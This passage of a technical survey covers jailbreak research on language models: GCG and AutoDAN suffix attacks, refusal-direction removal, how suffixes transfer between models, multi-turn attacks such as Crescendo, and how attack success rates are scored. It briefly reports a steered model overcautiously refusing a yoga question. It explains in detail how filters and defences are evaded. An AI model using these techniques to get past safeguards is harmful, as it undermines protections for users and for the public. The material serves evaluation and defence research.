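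A suffix attacker can work from an ordinary chat window, which a prefilling attacker can't, but has to pay for the search first. The two attacks are also detectable in different ways. A prefill is obvious from its place in the assistant's turn. A suffix arrives as user text, but its tokens are very improbable as language, and a filter can measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)]

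GCG suffixes have higher perplexity than ordinary sentences, so a perplexity filter can detect them. A prefill in plain English would pass the filter easily. Anyone running a downloaded model can also leave the filter out, as they can with Any-Depth Alignment.

### When an affirmative opening isn't enough

GCG's loss depends only on the probability of the response's opening, so the search can minimize this loss without producing anything harmful. The model may agree, restate the request and stop, or write something that only looks like an answer.

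In *AdvPrefix* (2024), Zhu, Amos and colleagues ran GCG on four models with 50 AdvBench requests and labelled 800 answers by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused. Gemma-2 rarely refused, and usually wrote the target opening and then gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer, such as a sarcastic one that deliberately misread the request. Lowering the loss reduced refusals but barely increased the number of harmful answers. When the researchers prefilled the opening, which takes the loss to zero, most of the failures remained.

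They also found that the standard opening was unnatural for some models, which made it harder for the search to find a suffix that produced it. They therefore chose an opening for each model and request, looking for one that the model was already fairly likely to write and that often led to a harmful answer when prefilled. The table shows the results of changing only this target and keeping the suffix at 20 tokens. A language model judged the answers, and the figures are percentages averaged over four runs.

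| Model | Standard opening: success | Standard opening: direct refusal | Standard opening: incomplete or unfaithful | Chosen opening: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0 | 72.3 | 14.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 41.6 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 84.8 | 42.0 |

The paper's main result for Llama-3, a rise from 14% to 80%, comes from a different attack that optimises the entire prompt. The same judge also helped choose the openings, which could have inflated the gains, but the relative improvements persisted with three other judges.

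Zhu and colleagues think newer models have been trained against the usual openings and that this training does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. They could not check what the developers had trained on, but the result fits the FAR.AI prefilling study, in which a generic opening did much worse than the best strategy.

Across this work's four models and 50 requests, suffix attacks tended to succeed more often when they targeted openings with a high prefilling success rate. This is direct evidence of a link between the two attacks, but it comes from comparing them on the same model with the same request and opening. It does not show that a model's overall prefilling score predicts its overall suffix score, especially if the two tests use different openings.

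### Readable attacks

Two groups working separately in 2023 gave the name AutoDAN to attacks that keep the text readable. The version in *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients, as GCG does, but also favours tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, which makes the prompts readable. The researchers report that these prompts easily pass perplexity filters and work better than unreadable ones on new harmful requests and on closed models.

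The other version, *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines prompts and keeps the most successful ones. The method takes less computation than GCG, but *AutoDAN* reports that it performs poorly on Llama-2 with a strong system prompt.

Making the attack text readable doesn't fix the problem with the objective. When Zhu, Amos and colleagues ran the gradient version on Llama-3, it succeeded 5.2% of the time with the standard opening as the target and 77.9% of the time with the openings they chose. The program wrote a whole 200-token prompt in that test, so it wasn't strictly a suffix attack, but the gain again came from changing the target.

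A perplexity filter may therefore stop GCG but do little against AutoDAN, although both attacks have the same objective. Testing such a filter only on GCG suffixes measures only whether it can recognise gibberish.

### The refusal direction

Researchers have looked at the model's internal state to explain why some suffixes work on many requests. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer updates. One can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and check whether harmful and harmless requests lie in different parts of it.

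*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* takes the average state over a set of harmful requests and subtracts the average over harmless ones:

r = mean state (harmful) − mean state (harmless)

The calculation uses the template tokens after the request, and gives one candidate for each layer and token position. The researchers kept the candidate that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects, and called it the refusal direction. If r̂ is the same vector scaled to length 1, they could remove the direction from any state h by computing

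h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* tested the refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma-7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Abliteration, discussed in the previous section, makes the removal permanent.

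The researchers then tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen-1.8B with 128 harmful requests. Without a suffix, the model's state had a large component along the refusal direction, and a random suffix of the same length changed it little. The adversarial suffix reduced this component to about the level for harmless requests. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The test covered only one suffix on one small model, but Ben-Tov and colleagues later found a similar effect on attention with many more suffixes.

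Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two other findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful.

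The last result resembles what *J-Anchor* found for long prefills, so both attacks may work by disconnecting refusal from the recognition of harm. If so, a defence that restores this connection could help against both. This is still a conjecture because the studies used different models and measurements.

### Transfer between models

A suffix transfers if it works on a model that wasn't used to find it. Transfer matters most for closed models, where an attacker can't compute gradients.

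Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests. The best single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without a suffix. When they tried several suffixes on each request and counted any success, the rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which might partly explain why the suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models.

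In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search several times and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. To isolate the effect of the suffix, they subtracted each model's ASR without the suffix from its ASR with it. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one Starling model. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

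The resistant models had all received preference training (RLHF or DPO), while models whose safety came only from supervised fine-tuning were much easier to attack. Even suffixes optimised directly on Llama-2-13B raised its ASR by only 4 percentage points on average. At least some of this apparent robustness probably came from the standard attack objective, because AdvPrefix reached 54.6% on Llama-3, which also had preference training, by changing the target opening.

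*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* claims that GCG suffixes are inherently universal and transferable, even when the search used one model and one request. This is nearly the opposite of what Meade and colleagues claim, but much of the disagreement may come from comparing typical suffixes with the strongest ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that most of their single-request suffixes worked on more than 2% of other requests, while the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Those figures are for transfer between requests on one model, but transfer between models could vary just as widely. Meade and colleagues dispute only that GCG reliably finds transferable suffixes.

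#### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked what the successful cases have in common. They used the 100 JailbreakBench requests and four models, with 10,000 suffixes for each of the two smallest models and 100 for each of the others. If a is the model's state after the plain request and aₛ is its state after the request with a suffix, they measured:

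- how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, a · r
- how far the suffix pushes the state back along that direction, a · r − aₛ · r
- how far the suffix moves the state at right angles to the refusal direction

They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each quantity changes the odds of success. For transfer between requests on one model, the push had the largest effect. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a push one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of success by about 12, with the other quantities at their averages. On Llama-3.2-1B, it multiplied them by about 2.4. Requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to attack on three of the four models, with no clear effect on Llama-2. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

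Suffixes transferred better from Llama, the more resistant model, to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama. In transfers from Llama to Qwen, how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction had a somewhat larger effect than the suffix's push. Too few transfers from Qwen to Llama succeeded to find any pattern.

These measurements leave much of the variation unexplained, particularly on Vicuna, and attempts to use them had modest effects. When the researchers reworded requests to activate the refusal direction less, success tended to rise, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama. Adding the push to GCG's objective raised average success on Llama from 1.4% to 2.1%. The refusal direction therefore partly explains transfer, but it is not enough to predict accurately whether a particular suffix will transfer.

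If some requests barely activate the refusal direction, the same suffix can score well on a test set that contains many of them and badly on another set, even with the same model.

### Results on newer models

GCG often has a low success rate on models from 2025. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it directly on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. With GPT-4o as the judge, it succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of harmful coding requests. It succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model.

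Suffixes also seem to transfer poorly to closed models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They transferred better within the Qwen3 family, succeeding roughly 22% to 30% of the time on larger models. These results are for prompt injection, so they don't directly measure refusal.

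These numbers don't prove robustness. Tan and colleagues used 200 steps with batches of 100, or about 20,000 evaluations, which is 8% of the original budget. They attribute the low score on GPT-OSS to the difficulty of optimising against a larger model, but their three models also come from different developers and had different training. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the final answer of the larger GPT-OSS-120B, at least one opening worked on nearly every request. The two studies used different models and requests, but GPT-OSS models don't resist every attack that works through the opening.

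Better search methods can also raise the success rate against an unchanged model. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new optimisers that raised success against a 2025 safety classifier from 48%, the best result for existing methods, to 80% on the same requests with the same computing budget. Testing with only the older optimisers would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness. The classifier labels requests as safe or unsafe, and a chat model that refuses requests might respond differently.

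Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text generally unreliable and recommend attacks that work with the wording directly. They also object to the common practice of running generic GCG with a small budget against a new defence and reporting the low success rate as evidence that the defence works.

GCG scores are hard to compare even on a single model. With a separate suffix for each request, the ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 56% in the original paper, 34.5% on HarmBench and 13% in AdvPrefix with the standard opening. The requests, judges and settings all differed. Early tests, such as those in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), often just searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. Tan and colleagues found that this method gave an ASR of 93.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 31 points higher than with GPT-4o as the judge.

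A low GCG score on a recent model is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and usually reflects the search more than the model. The final loss can help distinguish a failed search from a robust model. If the loss is still high, the search never produced the target opening, and the evaluator has learned little about what the model would do after it. If the loss is low and the answers are still harmless, the model resisted later in the answer, at least for that opening. Prefilling the same opening would show much of what the model does after it, using a small fraction of the compute, but would miss the suffix's own effect on the rest of the answer.

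## Multi-turn attacks

In a multi-turn attack, each turn is one message from the user and the model's answer to it. Prefilling and suffix attacks each rely on one main technique, but researchers use the term "multi-turn" for attacks that work in at least four ways, often in combination:

- Gradual escalation: the attacker opens with harmless questions about a topic and moves towards the harmful request in small steps.
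- Conditioning on the model's own answers: the attacker builds on text that the model has already written.
- Splitting: the attacker divides a harmful goal into parts that look harmless separately, then assembles the answers.
- Revision: the attacker reads each answer and uses it to decide what to send next.

Escalating requests, splitting a goal across turns and revising prompts call for different defences. An attacker who escalates usually has to ask for something harmful eventually, and the model could refuse then. An attacker who splits the goal may never have to, and perhaps no single answer is harmful, so the model would need to consider the whole conversation. Revising prompts doesn't require a conversation. PAIR, for example, sends each revised prompt as a fresh request.

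### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that combines gradual escalation with conditioning on the model's own answers. The attacker asks a general question, then keeps asking for more about something in the latest answer until the model produces the harmful content. Later messages can refer to the model's text with a word like "it", so the attacker rarely has to state the goal.

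To measure the effect of the earlier turns, the researchers took a short conversation that had achieved a mild goal, getting Llama-2-70B to write a paragraph containing profanity. Message A raised the general topic, message B narrowed it to one example, and message C asked the model to use that example. Llama-2 tended to start compliant answers with "Sure" and refusals with "I", so the researchers measured success by the probabilities of those two words.

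| Messages sent | Probability of a compliant opening |
|---|---|
| B | 36.2% |
| A, B | 99.99% |
| B, C | 17.3% |
| A, B, C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C reworded to name the content openly | below 1% |

Adding message A and its answer raised the probability that the model would begin its answer to the final request compliantly from 17.3% to 99.9%. A multi-turn attack can therefore also work by producing a compliant opening, without a prefill or an optimised suffix. If the model's refusal is shallow, the model is unlikely to refuse after that opening.

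Russinovich and colleagues take the last row as evidence that relying on the model's own text works better than stating the task. But the model's earlier answers were still in the context there, and the model may have refused simply because the final message was more explicit. Testing whether authorship matters would require putting the same earlier text in a user message and comparing the results.

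They also added the model's last answer to the context one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance rose as the answer got longer, except after a sentence noting that the content was controversial. The probability still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the passage as a whole.

Crescendomation, the automated version of Crescendo, uses GPT-4 to write the messages, with up to ten rounds per run and ten runs per request. When the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, so the attacker can learn from a refusal that is no longer in the target's context.

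On 50 AdvBench requests, runs succeeded 56.2% of the time on average with GPT-4 and 82.6% with Gemini Pro. The rates rise to 98% and 100% if a request counts as a success when at least one of ten runs succeeds. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and a second GPT-4 judge checked the first one's reasoning. The first judge's output sometimes said that an answer completed the task but still marked it as a failure because the answer broke safety rules.

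#### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking also puts a lot of text before the harmful request, but in one long prompt. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, often more than a hundred, and puts the real request at the end. The target has written none of this text, and the attacker gets no answers along the way. The prompt contains harmful material from the start, which an input filter may detect, whereas each of Crescendo's messages can look ordinary.

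In the same AdvBench test, many-shot jailbreaking averaged 37.0% on GPT-4 and 35.4% on Gemini Pro. These figures may understate how well the attack works. Russinovich and colleagues had no published code, so they wrote their own version, took the examples from another dataset and used 100 of them instead of the recommended 128.

### Human red teaming in 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence that single-turn tests can mislead. Experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) tried 240 HarmBench requests against four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. They used a chat interface and could choose between three levels of randomness, but could not prefill answers or see the model's internals.

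Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request. A second started from scratch if the first got only a partial answer, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as a success only if the red teamer, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o approved it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the attacks that people had approved.

The researchers compared this with six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG and PAIR. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

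| Defence | Human, multi-turn | GCG | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0 | 0 |

RR, also called circuit breakers, trains a model so that its internal states on harmful material no longer resemble those of the original model. LAT trains a model to stay safe when something disturbs its internal states. DERTA trains a model to refuse at later points in an answer as well as at the beginning. CYGNET is a closed model that uses circuit breaking. Its automated scores come from its developers' own tests, so they are not directly comparable with the other scores.

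The three open defences ranked in the same order against automated attacks as against human attackers, but the automated scores were a poor guide to the size of the gaps between them. RR and LAT were less than two points apart against the automated attacks and almost 24 points apart against people. CYGNET had the best automated score, but people broke it more often than RR.

The study does not isolate the effect of multiple turns, because the human attackers also had more time, a wide range of tactics and the ability to learn from each answer. About 92% of their successful attacks took more than one turn, but they were not asked to try the same requests in a single message. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. They also did not report human results for the undefended model, so the figures can't show how much protection each defence gave.

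An automated multi-turn attack later had similar success against circuit breakers. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 3.8% for unfamiliar single-turn attacks in earlier tests. The 54.2% figure came from an automatic scorer, and the researchers found that such scorers did not always match the paper's definition of success, but scoring errors alone cannot explain so large a gap.

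### Do the turns themselves matter?

A multi-turn attack might work just as well as one long message if it succeeds because of what the attacker says. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* with a method called M2S (multi-turn to single-turn). They took the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had released, removed the model's answers, and combined the user messages into a single prompt using three fixed formats.

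| Model | Original conversation | Individual formats | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The last column allows the single prompt three tries but the conversation only one, so it exaggerates the benefit of the single prompt. Comparing each format separately with the conversation is fairer, and the results are mixed. All three formats did better than the conversation on Mistral-7B but worse on Llama-3-70B. Llama Guard classified 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 57% to 59% of the prompts in each format.

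The scoring may also favour the single prompt. The judge scored only the last answer in a conversation, while the answer to a combined prompt responds to all the messages at once. An answer also needed a score of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 to count as harmful. When Ha and colleagues counted only perfect scores, the individual formats succeeded 16% to 23% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 32% for the conversation.

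Still, most of these attacks worked without the separate turns or the model's earlier answers, which is hard to explain if conversation is essential. M2S can't show whether anyone would have found these prompts without a conversation, because the red teamers developed them by reacting to a model's answers. When Ha and colleagues replayed the conversations on new models, the messages stayed the same whatever the model answered, so neither the multi-turn nor the single-turn attacks tested the effect of revising messages in response to the model.

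Some tactics needed multiple turns, such as telling the model to carry on after it has refused, which makes little sense without an earlier refusal. Tactics that bury the request among irrelevant instructions worked better in a single prompt than over several turns.

On LessWrong, Ingebretsen describes a related experiment that split a single-turn attack into several messages. This changed which models and safety filters were vulnerable, and resistance to one version did not imply resistance to the other. A model's result in one format may therefore not carry over to the other, even if the average success rate is nearly the same in both.

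### What drives the success rate

Published multi-turn attacks differ in so many ways that their scores are hard to compare. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds five of them from interchangeable parts. One part writes the messages, another repairs messages that fail, and a third, the control policy, decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. This design allows researchers to change the search budget, the judge or any one part while keeping everything else the same.

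They ran the attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. Each attack could send up to 50 messages with its original budget. The limited budget allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree unanimously. The table gives the success rates on GPT-4o in percent.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
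|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

Crescendo ranked fourth under the original conditions and first under the controlled ones. Foot-In-The-Door did almost as well with a smaller budget, but most of its apparent success depended on a lenient judge. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half when the budget was reduced. Crescendo did slightly better with a smaller budget, presumably by chance, which suggests that differences of about five points mean little here.

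Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a score, so the last two columns probably miss some real successes. The change in ranking is more informative than the drop in scores. The ranking also depended on the model. On GPT-5, X-Teaming led under controlled conditions with 25.2%, compared with 18.3% for Crescendo.

To see which parts of Crescendo mattered, the researchers replaced them one at a time. The way it writes messages mattered most, and every alternative they tried lowered the success rate substantially. Better repair and control policies gave moderate gains. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks overall, write each message during the conversation, while the other three plan their messages in advance.

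This comparison may favour Crescendo's message writer, since the other writers were combined with parts designed for a different attack. But the researchers also used the results to build a new attack from Crescendo's messages and X-Teaming's repair and control, and it beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. This is reasonable evidence that the parts contribute something of their own.

### Are they just repeated attempts?

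A multi-turn attacker gets many answers from the model, and any attack appears more successful with more tries. The conversation may add nothing beyond these extra tries. If so, success should depend mainly on the number of messages, and what the attacker writes or learns between them shouldn't matter much.

Some of the evidence supports this. Across the four models in the budget test, the success rates of Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming fell by 12 to 36 percentage points when they had fewer messages. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming's pool of different strategies with repeated random runs of Crescendo's single strategy. Crescendo's message writer reached a high success rate within a few runs, and with enough runs the two approaches did about equally well. For an attacker who can keep restarting, elaborate planning may work little better than repeated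 attempts.

But repeated attempts can't fully explain the attacks' success. With only ten messages and no restarts, Crescendo succeeded on 46% to 67% of requests for three of the four models, even when all three judges had to agree. Replacing its message writer lowered success under the same budget. The Llama-2 experiment involved no repeated attempts because it measured the probability of a compliant opening directly. That probability depended heavily on the earlier turns.

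An experiment on feedback supports the same conclusion. Many automated attackers use a judge to score each answer, and move on to the next turn only when the score beats the previous best. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) put a program between the target and the attacker that rewrote the target's answers. The rewritten answers kept their meaning, but the attacker's judge rated them as more harmful, so the scores overstated the attacker's progress. When the program rewrote only the first answer, X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-4o still fell substantially. The attacker could send as many messages as before, but it was revising them based on misleading scores.

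This evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of feedback from that of the number of attempts. If a harmless answer gets the maximum score, the attacker stops early as if it had succeeded, so it also makes fewer attempts. Gong and colleagues also found that X-Teaming did worse when they made it move on after some failed turns instead of revising. But that change removes attempts as well as feedback, so it is weak evidence about which of them matters.

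The cleanest test would compare three attackers with the same number of messages, one repeating the plain request, one revising a single prompt, and one holding a conversation. Neither *MT-JailBench* nor the Crescendo experiments includes this comparison. The closest is the AdvBench test by Russinovich and colleagues, in which PAIR's average success rate was 40.0% on GPT-4 and 33.0% on Gemini Pro, well below Crescendo's. However, the two attacks had different budgets. On current evidence, repetition explains much of the reported success of some attacks, but the content of the conversation and the attacker's use of the model's answers also matter.

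### MultiBreak

A fixed set of conversations is cheaper to run than adaptive attacks, and it gives every model the same test instead of a different conversation. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides 10,389 such conversations, each with two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful goals.

The researchers produced the conversations in repeated rounds. In each round, language models wrote candidates, which the researchers tested on four open models. They kept the conversations that worked in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge, had another model rewrite borderline cases, and trained the writing models on the successes before the next round. Success rates on the final set are high partly because it contains only conversations that had already worked on some model.

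The conversations also transferred to closed models that were not used to select them. Llama Guard judged 74.8% of them successful on GPT-4.1-mini at the first attempt, and 88.4% within ten attempts. A separate set of 880 conversations, built by attacking GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 32.4% of the time on GPT-5. In a comparison with one attempt per request, the main set of fixed conversations did better on GPT-4.1-mini than X-Teaming, which adapts to the target (71.0% against 49.9%). But the researchers had already done much of the search for the fixed conversations on other models, as with a transferred suffix.

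The judges' results differed widely. On a 7B DeepSeek model, Llama Guard classified 83.3% of first attempts as successful, while GPT-4o-mini classified only 26.6% as successful. When people checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's answers, they agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 13% of the time. But Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the answers that people considered harmless.

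In the main comparison in *MultiBreak*, multi-turn attacks beat single-turn ones by a margin that grew with the number of turns, but the single-turn prompts came from a different generator. In a smaller test with 50 new requests and no selection for success, extra turns helped, but the benefit was often small and didn't always grow with more turns. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain requests worked 8.0% of the time, conversations of two to six turns 20.8%, and conversations of seven to ten turns 14.8%. On the DeepSeek model, the three figures were 14.0%, 16.8% and 17.8%.

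#### Results with two defences

Song and colleagues tested two defences designed for multi-turn attacks. X-Boundary adds a trained component to the model, so they could use it only on an open model. NBF-LLM follows the conversation and tries to stop it from becoming unsafe. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

| Model | No defence | X-Boundary | NBF-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
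| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% | 18.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.0% | not applicable | 19.4% |

Both defences stopped most of the attacks, but they worked better on some topics than others. They were very effective against requests about breaking into computer systems, which were among the easiest to get answered without a defence. Risky professional advice, such as medical or financial, remained one of the most common topics of successful attacks.

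These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because the conversations were fixed in advance. An attacker who could read the defended model's answers could revise their approach after a refusal. A fixed set of conversations measures escalation and splitting reasonably well, but it does not test this kind of revision.

### Harmfulness inside the model

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* suggests that a model still represents a request as harmful when it complies at the end of a long conversation. The researchers ran Crescendo, X-Teaming and a third attack, ActorAttack, on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a harmfulness direction in the same way as the refusal direction, but from harmful and harmless conversations. They then checked how well it separated new harmful conversations from harmless ones.

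Separation was weak in the early turns and much better in later ones, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The simplest explanation, which the researchers mention as a possibility, is that the attacker's later messages are more openly harmful. But the last message wasn't the only source of the signal, because separation generally got worse when they removed the earlier conversation. It also got worse when they merged the whole conversation into one message, so the turns seem to help the model recognise harm, even though M2S attacks can work without them.

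The researchers also looked for a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, as a rough stand-in for refusal. This direction was less consistent and had little in common with the harmfulness direction. The model can apparently represent a conversation as harmful and still comply. *J-Anchor* found something similar for long prefills, except that the harmfulness signal there weakened as the answer went on, while here it strengthened.

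Directions from different attacks were also fairly dissimilar, and a direction that worked for one attack usually worked less well for another. A detector trained only on Crescendo conversations may therefore miss some X-Teaming attacks.

The same paper describes a result from Bullwinkel and colleagues that seems to conflict with this. As Crescendo conversations went on, the model's internal states moved closer to those for harmless content. But Bullwinkel and colleagues measured these states during the model's answer, while the newer study measured them at the end of the user's message. A model could represent the request as harmful but its own answer as harmless. That would help explain why circuit breakers, which depend on the model's internal states, often fail to trigger. This explanation is speculative, because Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five hand-written attacks on one model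 and the newer results are only correlations.

### Reporting a multi-turn result

To compare two multi-turn results, readers need to know the turn limit, the reset rules, the feedback the attacker received and the criteria for success. Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend fixing the number of attempts before the test, so that an evaluator can't keep going until the score looks right.

A turn limit can be ambiguous. In Crescendomation, a refused message uses up one of the ten rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed ten turns and ten deleted refusals, which could mean up to twenty messages. Reporting the total number of messages sent to the target, including deleted ones, would remove the ambiguity. For human attackers, the time limit and the number of people also matter.

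Resets, which include deleting a refused message, going back to an earlier turn and restarting the conversation, matter a great deal for some defences. In the study by Li and colleagues, red teamers reported that once RR had responded with gibberish, it kept doing so, and they had to go back or restart. RR would have been much harder to break without resets. CYGNET's public chat interface ends the conversation when its safety mechanism triggers, but the developer interface did not. Counting only successes before the mechanism triggered gave an attack success rate of 70.4%, and including later ones gave 77.5%.

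Feedback to the attacker can range from none, as in *MultiBreak*, to the full answer with a judge's score and explanation. The report should also state whether the same judge guides the attacker and decides the final result. If so, the attacker may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, and the success rate will be too high.

The criterion for a successful attack has to specify which answers the judge reads. Ha and colleagues scored only the last answer in each conversation, whereas Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check every answer and counted a conversation as harmful if any answer was harmful. Neither rule would reliably catch a split attack, in which the harm appears only when someone combines the answers. To catch one, the judge needs the whole conversation and a description of the original goal.

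## What an attack success rate measures

To calculate an attack success rate (ASR), an evaluator has to decide how many attempts the attacker gets at each request and which answers count as harmful. Either decision can change the score by tens of percentage points for the same model and attack.

### One attempt, one strategy or a pool

Struppek and colleagues tried 23 prefilling strategies on every request, each in five versions, so their data support at least three different scores. Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if version v of strategy a succeeds on request r and 0 if it fails, and let n be the number of requests. The simplest score allows one attempt per request, with a fixed strategy and version:

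ASR_one = (1/n) × Σᵣ S(r, a, v)

The best-strategy score allows all five versions of a strategy and counts a request as a success if any of them works. The evaluator calculates this for each strategy over the whole request set and reports the highest result:

ASR_best = maxₐ [(1/n) × Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)]

The pooled score counts a request as a success if any version of any strategy works:

ASR_any = (1/n) × Σᵣ maxₐ,ᵥ S(r, a, v)

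Suppose there are four requests, and one strategy works on the first and second while another works on the second and third. ASR_best is then 50% and ASR_any is 75%.

The best-strategy score applies to an attacker who knows of one reliable method and uses it every time. The pooled score applies to an attacker who tries everything, but only if that person can recognise a good answer. Someone with 115 answers about a dangerous procedure, many of them refusals and some wrong, may need expertise to find the useful one.

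A pooled score can be high even if single attempts rarely work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 2%, five attempts succeed 9.6% of the time, and 115 attempts succeed 90.2% of the time.

### Why real requests don't follow this formula

The 90% figure holds only if every request is equally hard. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success on a tenth of the requests and no chance on the rest. The average is still 2%, but the ASR after 115 attempts is only about 10%, because the attacker can break only that tenth. For a given average, differences in difficulty can only lower the success rate over several attempts. An evaluator therefore can't work out a pooled score from the average success rate of one attempt.

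Researchers have studied this mostly with Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024. The attacker sends N random variations of a refused request, for instance with altered characters. The attack needs only text access, and no attempt depends on the result of an earlier one.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models how the success of this attack grows. In his model, the probability that variation a of request r gets a harmful answer is

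p = exp(−α − η/T), up to a maximum of 1

where α is a barrier that belongs to the request, η is a further barrier that depends on the random variation, and T is the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is. The formula comes from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers, but it can be useful even if the analogy is loose. Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of α across requests, the average and spread of a second quantity that governs η, and the correlation between the two.

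His fitted values show how much the spread matters. For a typical request, one attempt succeeds about 6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5% on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the two look about equally vulnerable. But requests differ far more in difficulty on Llama. With these values, the model predicts that about 14% of requests would survive 100 variations on Llama, compared with about 3% on Qwen. (Biroli tuned the strength of the variations separately for each model, so this doesn't rank them by safety.)

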